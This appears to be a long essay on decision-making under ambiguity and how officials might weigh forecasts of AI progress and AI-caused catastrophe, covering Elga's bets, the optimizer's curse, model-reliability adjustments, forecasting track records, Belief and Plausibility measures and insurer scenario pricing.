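Savage's axioms don't answer this question, because they only require a person's choices to be consistent with each other. A man who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can keep that belief forever without breaking any axiom, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Gilboa and colleagues therefore think that rational beliefs must also agree with the evidence, and preferably be based on it. When the evidence is too thin to support any probability, a person has to break either this requirement or one of the axioms, so neither option is perfectly rational.

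Gilboa and colleagues' main example is a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. It would prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows how many. The official will face bereaved parents, and perhaps lawsuits, whatever the decision. Gilboa and colleagues do not think it would be rational to pick a probability arbitrarily and act on it. They describe two common alternatives. One is to keep to normal practice unless there is good reason to change it, and the other is to guard against the worst case.

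Suppose the plausible range is 10 to 30 deaths a year without the vaccine and 5 to 32 with it. The midpoints are 20 and 18.5, so an official who averages would add the vaccine, while one who follows the worst-case rule would not. The worst-case rule does not require a made-up probability, but it does depend on the top of each range. If the highest plausible number of deaths with the vaccine had been 29, the rule would have favoured adding it. The official would therefore have to justify two arbitrary numbers to the parents instead of one.

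Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask what people who hold several probabilities are supposed to be unsure about. On the strictest view of probability as personal belief, there is no true probability to be unsure about. They also discuss the mathematician Émile Borel's idea that the true probability is the one shared by the best-informed people. People could then be unsure about it because they may not know what those people would say. But even the best-informed people disagree about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

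Caution about unknown odds can also be reasonable for someone whose only aim is to do good. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, distinguishes caution about unknown odds from caution about known ones. In her example, a trip to the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. If the chances are 20%, 40% and 40%, the average value is 4. Someone who cares more about how things go in bad weather might value the trip at 3.12, even though the odds are known. If forecasts instead put the average value anywhere from 3.3 to 4.7, a person as averse to ambiguity as possible would value the trip at 3.3, the lowest of those averages.

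Buchak concludes that ambiguity aversion can be a good reason to divide money among charities. Suppose a donor can fund two research programmes, X and Y, exactly one of which is on the right track. Giving the full donation to X saves 104 lives if X is right, and giving it all to Y saves 100 if Y is right. The donor puts the chance that X is right somewhere between 30% and 70%.

| Donation | Average lives saved if X has a 30% chance | If X has a 50% chance | If X has a 70% chance |
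|---|---|---|---|
| All to X | 31.2 | 52 | 72.8 |
| All to Y | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Half to each | 50.6 | 51 | 51.4 |

A donor who averages over the range gives everything to X. A donor who follows the worst-case rule splits the money, accepting one fewer life saved at the midpoint so that the result hardly depends on the unknown chance. Splitting the money reduces the effect of the unknown chance, as Raiffa's coin does, but no coin has to land first, so the donor has nothing to go back on. This works only because one programme succeeds when the other fails. Splitting the money would protect the donor much less if both programmes failed in the same circumstances.

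### Elga's two bets

Philosophers argue about the same question in terms of belief. A degree of belief is sharp if it is a single number, such as 45%, and imprecise if it covers a range. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example that seems to call for a range. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be odd to insist on a 54% chance that the next object is toothpaste, and more natural to give a range of 10% to 80%.

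Elga nevertheless thinks that a perfectly rational person always has sharp degrees of belief. His argument uses two bets on some statement, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Someone offers you bet A and, right after it, bet B. You know in advance that both are coming, and your opinion about rain won't change in between. If you take both, you win $5 for certain, so it makes no sense to reject both. Someone with a sharp probability of rain never rejects both, because bet A is worth taking when that probability is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%.

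A person who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80% and applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately rejects both. If the chance of rain is *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average, which is −$5 when *p* is 80%. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars on average, which is −$7.50 when *p* is 10%. Many other rules for imprecise beliefs also permit rejecting both bets.

A person whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities could bet using the midpoint of that range. But then someone whose range is 10% to 80% should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste. Elga sees no point in denying that the evidence supports an exact probability and then requiring an exact price.

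Some defenders of imprecise beliefs agree that a rational person may reject both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi saw nothing wrong with using different probabilities for two separate decisions. This position is hard to accept when the person knows both bets are coming and cares only about money.

A more convincing reply is that people should look ahead. Suppose a woman who follows the worst-case rule has already taken bet A. She will take bet B as well, because bet A alone has a worst case of −$5 and adding bet B guarantees her $5. If she rejects bet A, she will reject bet B too and end up with nothing. Knowing this, she takes bet A and then bet B and gets the $5, while her beliefs remain imprecise throughout. This reply means that the value of bet B depends on what else she holds, but the value of insurance also depends on what else a person holds.

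Looking ahead solves this problem because the woman knows what is coming. In politics, decisions on related measures are often years apart, and nobody knows which measures will follow. A ministry that applies the worst-case rule to each measure as it comes up could reject two that would clearly have been worth adopting together.

Elga's conclusion applies only to perfectly rational people, so a limited human being might still do well with a range of probabilities. It also allows two experts with the same evidence to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 10%, as long as each is prepared to act on a definite figure.

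### Preferring one's own judgement at equal odds

Someone who would rather bet on their own prediction than on a lottery with the same chance of winning isn't necessarily breaking Savage's axioms. The axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with each other, but they don't restrict what the person values, which can include credit for being right. The football fan in the earlier example valued credit at $1 and minded blame as much as losing 50 cents. With a $15 prize, that fan should choose the football bet over a lottery with a 50% chance of winning if the football bet's chance is at least about 48.5%. When the chance is below 50%, the fan gives up a little money on average for some enjoyment, as people do when they buy a ticket to the match.

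The preference should fade as the stakes rise, unless credit and blame grow with them. With a prize of $15,000 and the same feelings about credit and blame, the fan should give up less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The preference is also rational only if the two chances really are equal. Heath and Tversky's students overrated their chances in their strong subject, so part of what looked like a harmless taste was a mistake about the odds.

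Learning can also be a reason to bet on one's own judgement. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that her predictions are right 60% of the time or 80% of the time. Her chance of winning a bet on her next prediction is 70%, the same as in a lottery she could enter instead. If she bets on herself, she should raise her estimate of her next chance to about 71.4% after a win or lower it to about 66.7% after a loss. She can bet on herself again after a win and switch to the lottery after a loss. This gives her an overall 71% chance of winning the second bet, compared with 70% if she had learned nothing.

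The same reasoning favours unknown odds more generally. If every mixture in Ellsberg's unknown urn is equally likely and the player puts the ball back after each draw, someone who draws a red ball has about a 67% chance of drawing red again. A player who will bet twice should therefore start with the unknown urn. In both cases, though, the advantage exists only if betting is the only way to learn. The woman could write down her predictions, check them later and learn just as much.

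Officials have less reason to trust their own judgement when they cannot learn from the results of their decisions. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a president who goes to war or rescues a bank never finds out what would have happened otherwise. An official may see a decision turn out well without learning whether the judgement behind it was good. People also cannot improve their judgement about human extinction through repeated experience, because nobody would survive it.

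The biggest difference between a private bettor and an official is who bears the loss. A football fan who accepts worse odds out of pride loses his own money. Suppose an emergency plan will save 1,000 people if a forecast is right. An official's own forecast has a 70% chance of being right, and another method's has a 76% chance. If the official chooses the first because a personal success would bring more credit, the plan saves 60 fewer people on average, and the public gains nothing from the credit. Blame can distort the choice in the same way if the official prefers whichever option is easier to excuse. The preference does the public no harm when the odds are exactly equal, but officials rarely know that they are, and the prospect of credit gives them a motive to think so.

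Accountability is a better reason, because an official owes the public an explanation that a private bettor doesn't, so the official in the vaccine example can't simply choose a number. The duty to explain favours a published model over a hunch, because other people can check the model's assumptions. But an official who can't say why a model produced its answer isn't in a good position to defend it either. Understanding the basis of a forecast helps people feel competent, so the preference for feeling competent and the duty to explain can favour the same choice. They conflict when an official feels sure of a view but can't give reasons for it.

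The difference also matters when someone refuses information. A private player who doesn't want to hear whether the ball is yellow is protecting a plan that affects only her. If a minister turns down a free study of a new AI system because the results might upset a settled policy, the people exposed to the system lose the benefit of the study, even though they had no say in the policy. Siniscalchi's remedy suits an official better than a private player because governments can bind themselves by law. A minister who fears overreacting to the results could first publish what the government would do in response to each one, and then commission the study.

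## When does a forecasting model deserve less weight than one's own judgement?

A forecasting model deserves less weight than one's own judgement when that judgement draws on evidence the model leaves out, or when the judgement has a better record on similar questions. People can compare records on AI progress because the outcomes are soon known. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophe, so people can only ask how each estimate was made and how likely it is to be wrong.

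### Allowing for a flawed model

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a rule. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* if *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* if not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

A model supplies only *P*(*X* if *A*). The reader has to judge how likely the argument is to be sound, and how high the risk would be if it isn't. Here are two invented cases:

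| Model's estimate | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it isn't | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 1% | 4.6% |
| One in a million | 90% | 1% | About 0.1% |

In the first case, doubt about the model cuts the estimate by more than half. In the second, the reader trusts the model much more but still estimates a risk about a thousand times higher than the model's. Doubt moves an estimate towards the figure the reader would give without the model, so it lowers a high estimate and raises a very low one.

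Ord and colleagues were writing about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. They accept that doubt about a report can lower the estimated risk in other cases, but it usually raises an estimate of one in a billion because almost any other figure is higher.

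Under this rule, the weight of advice can also be read as the chance that the model is sound. The reader in the first case would have said 1% without the model and ended at 4.6%. That is 40% of the way to the model's figure, which matches the 40% chance that the model is sound. By that standard, the policymakers in Paris, who moved about 22% of the way, treated the climate models as having roughly a one in five chance of being sound.

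Ord and colleagues judge the chance that a model is sound by asking whether the background theory is adequate, whether the particular model is adequate if the theory is, and whether the calculation is correct. For a model of AI progress, the theory might be that computing power and better algorithms drive progress, and the model would be a specific set of equations and inputs. If the three chances are 80%, 60% and 95%, the model is about 46% likely to be sound. A model can be adequate without being exactly correct. If its date for some milestone is off by two years, it may still be good enough for a decision about the 2040s.

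Mistakes in calculation are more common than people assume. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. They also cite estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in every journal were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading ones. This range is a minimum for the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted.

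The risk if the model is wrong is the harder number to estimate. In the second case, replacing the reader's 1% with 0.01% lowers the answer from 0.1% to about 0.001%, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess, and refining the model would hardly help. A second argument would help more. If it is also 90% likely to be sound, and its flaws are unrelated to the first one's, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the reader's estimate drops to about 0.01%. Two safety arguments from one AI company, built on the same tests, would not be independent in this way.

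### Picking the largest estimate

Even a model that is right on average can mislead someone who uses it to choose, because the highest of several estimates is usually too high by chance. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and the estimate of each one's value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A person who picks the project with the highest estimate will expect a value of 0.85 on average and get zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this example in *The optimizer's curse* and named the effect.

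The disappointment is smaller when the projects differ in true value, because the project ranked first is then more likely to be the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures from a faulty simulation, but the pattern still held.

Readers can make the same mistake with SaferAI's study of nine cyber attack scenarios. The largest of the nine loss estimates is probably too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Likewise, a newspaper that prints the highest of a dozen probabilities of doom probably overstates the risk, and a minister who quotes the lowest probably understates it.

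Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior:

adjusted estimate = prior average + *k* × (estimate − prior average)

*k* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose the true benefits of AI safety projects average 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 1. Project A has an estimated benefit of 5, with a standard error of 2, so the weight on its estimate, *k*, is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and its adjusted benefit is 1.8. Project B has an estimated benefit of 3, with a standard error of 0.5, so its *k* is 0.8 and its adjusted benefit is 2.6. A funder should therefore choose B.

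The prior can come from the options being compared instead of from a personal hunch. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper its author published a year later. This method uses the spread of the estimates to determine how far to shrink them. If the estimates for many similar projects have a variance of 5 and errors account for 4 of it, the true values have a variance of about 1.

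Shrinking is therefore right when an estimate is noisy, the comparable cases really are comparable, and nobody has already shrunk the figure. The second condition can fail without anyone noticing. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster pace and the earlier one. This was a reasonable hedge, but it led him to predict progress that was too slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. The best score on its index of capabilities then rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years, so those slower years were no longer a good guide.

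### Counting the same doubt twice

The reader who arrived at 4.6% has already allowed for the model's unreliability. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 2 would halve its chance. At 4.6%, the precaution averts 2.3 units of loss on average, so it is worth buying. If an official then multiplies that benefit by 40% because the model has only a 40% chance of being sound, the benefit falls to 0.92 and the official refuses to pay, having counted the same doubt twice, once in the probability and again in the decision.

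A dislike of unknown odds, which some decision theorists consider rational, wouldn't justify the official's second discount. That dislike applies to the spread of possible losses, so here it favours the precaution, which narrows the spread. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 10 units if the model is sound and 1 if it isn't. With it, the expected loss is 7 or 2.5. The weighted average is 4.6 without the precaution and 4.3 with it. If the official penalises each loss by its square, as in the earlier example of the smooth model, the equivalent sure losses are about 6.4 and 4.8, which strengthens the case for the precaution. Aversion to unknown odds could count against a precaution that might backfire, but then the official would be doubting the precaution rather than the model.

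Double counting is even easier when several people handle an estimate. If a modeller halves 8% to allow for errors, and an adviser and then a minister each halve it again for the same reason, the government acts on 1%, although each of them thought only one halving was needed. Repeated caution can also make an estimate too high. SaferAI's method multiplies four quantities, and if the expert responsible for each one raises it by half to be safe, the total comes out about five times too high.

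The usual label "low confidence" makes this worse, because a reader can't tell whether the number beside it already allows for the doubt. AI Futures publishes the model's output next to the author's adjusted figure, which at least shows what the author has already adjusted.

### The case against AI extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that no adjustment can fix the probabilities people give for human extinction by AI. In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download, needs reasons it can explain to those who lose by it. They hold that a forecaster's number is only as good as its justification, and they find only three ways to justify one.

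An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species and to the industrial revolution, and neither is evidence about whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent system. Theory can also support an estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects these to large ones. No such theory exists for the technological and political unknowns in AI.

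That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. The participants' written reasons rarely relied on a quantitative model.

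A good record elsewhere can't settle who is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates the probability of very unlikely events. With a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse. With the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. Only 1% of the events fall in the range where the two forecasters differ, and there the difference in score is tiny compared with the variation due to chance.

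They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. The logarithmic score can also raise estimates. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to report the upper part of their range.

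One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low either. This objection is strongest against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. They could not know that without some estimate of their own.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that governments can't avoid the choice, since doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. On this view, risk management normally relies on rough expert judgements, and nothing better is available when a decision is due. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs 100 units. On average, the restriction is worth having if that chance is above 2%. A government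 that sets every estimate aside and does nothing is acting as if the chance were below 2%.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts might also be too low, but think that whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify the numbers first. This principle is about the use of power and has no bearing on how likely extinction is. An official could accept it, privately believe the risk is 3%, and still decline to impose the restriction because the public couldn't check the figure. The official would be giving the estimate less weight in the decision for a reason unrelated to the odds, which involves no double counting.

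Their thought experiment is weaker than it first appears, partly because it concerns probabilities near 1% or below. The expert panel's estimate of a 62% chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 is far above that range, and forecasters can build a record on smaller versions of such events. Even for very small probabilities, if a track record can't show that a forecaster's 1% is wrong when the truth is one in a million, it also can't show that someone who says one in a million is right.

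The critics' strongest point against the averaging rule is that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. The 40% and the 1% in the first case above are guesses, so any final estimate based on them is a guess too. But the rule keeps the guesses separate, so a critic who thinks the 40% should be 10% can recalculate and get 1.9%.

### Whose intuition deserves trust

If the numbers are partly guesses, it matters whose judgement is reliable. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders and others make good decisions in seconds, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the person must have learned them through long practice with prompt feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well, but stock pickers do not. They warned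 that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

Nobody's intuition about an AI catastrophe meets the conditions for reliable intuition, because there has been no such event to learn from and any cues to it are unproven. This applies equally to the researcher who feels sure that AI will kill everyone and to the one who feels sure that the idea is absurd.

People get regular practice at judging some of the steps on the way. An engineer who has launched hundreds of training runs learns within days or weeks whether each one worked, and can develop a feel for what the next one will do. A hospital's security staff see attacks succeed and fail every month. Diplomats get much less practice with treaties, because few come up in a career and years pass before anyone knows whether one has worked. So the engineer may be right to overrule a forecasting model on the next year's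 capabilities and wrong to overrule it on how many criminal groups will use them. Both judgements may feel equally sound to the engineer, who can't tell from felt competence where the skill ends.

The same test applies to the people who supply a model's inputs. SaferAI's nine experts work in cybersecurity, where feedback is frequent, but nobody had long experience of attackers using advanced AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher, relied on his own reflection for the probabilities in his later premises, such as the chance that humanity permanently loses control. When a model of catastrophe and a person's hunch both rest on untrained intuition, the weakness of the hunch is no reason to trust the model. The model's advantage is that other people can find a weak premise and change it.

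### The record on AI progress

Judgement and models have had real tests in forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the answers to the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, out of 172, that have now been resolved. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (reading long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

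| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was two to four times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios together would overstate the specialists' advantage, because all four results had the same cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models. The forecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

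Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' figures, at least for AI.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. On questions like these, a person should hesitate to overrule even a crude model. However, the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which AI benchmarks are not.

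Later forecasts had the same fault. Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's scenario with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix real software.

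| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified score in mid 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
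| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel he sat on. Researchers' forecasts were worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. He blames some of his misses on measuring progress in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%.

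Todd found that the leaders of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts and were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. They had seen unreleased systems and got quick feedback on their predictions, so their judgement drew on evidence that public models lacked. They also had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, and 18 months of fast progress would make any optimist's forecasts look more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on growth and employment by now.

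*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that its measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The estimate depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. They also found that a graph published with the scenario had plotted the wrong curve. Progress in coding was at 66% of the pace of the published curve and 104% of the pace of a correct one. Anyone who had discounted the scenario because of that graph would have mistaken a plotting error for a fault in the model.

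They graded their own work, though they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet. Todd's estimate of the pace, 70% to 90%, is a little more favourable. He considers *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and notes that it described the outcome its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

### An input that may have been wrong

A forecasting model can have sensible equations but inaccurate inputs. Companies usually keep secret how much computing power they use to train their AI systems, so many forecasts rely on outside estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for its Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according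 to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and some of these advanced the state of the art.

Suppose AI improves in a year as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would explain. A modeller who believes that companies used five times as much computing power would credit better algorithms with the remaining factor of two. If companies had only doubled their computing power, algorithms would account for a factor of five, and a forecast in which progress slows when chips or money run short would predict too sharp a slowdown. The error would also distort estimates of how fast AI could accelerate its own development, because algorithm research is the part of that work that AI systems can increasingly do themselves.

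The effect could be smaller. If outsiders overestimated by the same factor every year, they got the growth rate right and only the level wrong. Kaplan's figures cover only Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo had already guessed in February that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, although they stressed how unsure they were.

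A forecast based only on the first stage of training can also miss later improvement. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because their later training differed. Errors like these are a reason to follow Sarma and colleagues' recommendation that independent teams attack the main assumptions of compute-based models and compare the predictions with events. Someone who merely feels that a model is wrong has no particular reason to assume that its forecast is too high.

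### From progress to catastrophe

Accuracy about AI progress does not carry over to accuracy about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' scores on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks. The best and worst short-term forecasters were about equally worried about extinction, so we can't use the scores to decide whose estimate to believe.

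The forecasting record can still change one part of an estimate, the probability of each scenario. The official who combined the panel's estimates for rapid and slow AI progress (10% and 2%) gave rapid progress a one in four chance, and so arrived at a 4% chance of catastrophe. If the record persuades her to give rapid progress a three in four chance, her estimate becomes 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower in each scenario would go from 0.04% to 0.08% on the same evidence. Both estimates would double, so they would still differ by a factor of a hundred.

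## How can a decision use AI risk estimates without trusting a single number?

Officials can avoid relying on one figure by recording how much evidence lies behind each estimate, having specialists price particular disasters, or choosing a policy that does acceptably well whichever estimate is right. These methods go further than showing officials every model's forecast and leaving them to decide what to do about the differences. But each method still depends on someone's judgement, so felt competence can influence the result.

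### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability mixes what the evidence supports with what nobody knows. "P(doom)", the popular name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, has this fault, according to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. The answers give two measures:

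- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim.
- Plausibility is what is left of 100% after subtracting the strength of the evidence against the claim.

Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who goes by the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

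More generally, an expert divides 100% into evidence for the claim (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The last formula assumes that the hidden part resembles the visible part. If each hidden side of the die were instead equally likely to be starred or blank, the probability would be 5/12 (about 42%) rather than 1/3.

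In an invented example, a grid engineer and an economist both estimate a 10% chance that an AI-assisted attack will black out a major city within five years.

| Adviser | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 6% | 54% | 40% | 6% | 46% |
| Economist | 1% | 9% | 90% | 1% | 91% |

If a new finding moves one percentage point from the evidence against to the evidence for, the engineer's probability rises to about 12% and the economist's to 20%. An official who hears only "10%" from each of them would not know that the economist's figure could easily change. With the full table, the official might pay for a study before acting on that figure.

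The measures can also show what a disagreement is about. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' initial median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was near 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could hold the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against it and the concerned group thought almost nothing was known. The groups' arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody asked either group to state its Belief.

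Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined estimate depends on how much of the remaining 85% and 80% is evidence against a catastrophe and how much is ignorance. It also depends on how to handle conflict between one expert's evidence for a catastrophe and the other's evidence against it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

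| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts often read the same reports, and for such cases Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.

This sensitivity to the choice of rule is a serious weakness, and Lohn acknowledges it. But the main objection is that Plausibility is a poor guide to how much danger there is. A disaster that nobody has studied has no evidence against it, so its Plausibility is 100%. Lohn expects that such high figures may motivate more aggressive policy. An official who applied the worst-case rule to them would treat every unstudied disaster as certain.

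The method makes the influence of felt competence easier to see but does not remove it. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have. People who feel knowledgeable will probably name a high fraction, which narrows the gap between their Belief and Plausibility whether or not they are right. An analyst can correct for this by treating part of an expert's evidence as ignorance. If an expert claims 20% evidence for a catastrophe, 80% against and no ignorance, and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the shares become 6% for, 24% against and 70% ignorance. Belief falls from 20% to 6%, but Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%. Distrusting an expert therefore doesn't simply make the danger look smaller, as marking down a single probability can. But the 30% is the analyst's own judgement and may reflect how competent the analyst feels.

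Lohn had not found anyone who had applied these measures to AI risk, and does not claim that they would be more accurate than probabilities. The argument for them is that they would make discussion clearer, and an experiment with officials could test whether they do.

### Writing disasters and pricing them

Belief and Plausibility apply only to dangers that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the problem that some harms from AI may not be on anyone's list. People also tend to assume that the worst event in the past is the worst that can happen. Their proposal has scenario writers invent catastrophes and insurance underwriters, who judge and price risks for a living, estimate how likely and how costly they are. Each round has three steps:

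1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have really happened, publishes the result with the story, and starts on another.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme once asked them to imagine a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and some radioactive caesium. The instructions gave the wind speed and the contaminated area, and the insurers estimated their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues outline a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway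 cars.

Suppose underwriters have priced three stories, with these invented figures:

| Event | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a hospital group | 10% | $200 million | $20 million |
| AI-assisted failure of a power grid | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million |
| AI-designed nerve agent on a subway | 0.1% | $40 billion | $40 million |

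The total is $110 million a year. If only the hospital attack has ever happened, an analyst who relies on history would estimate $20 million. Some analysts would think of the other events without a formal exercise. If an analyst has a probability π of taking each one into account, the average shortfall is

(1 − π) × expected loss from the imagined events

With π at 20%, the shortfall is 0.8 × $90 million = $72 million, so the analyst's estimate would average $38 million.

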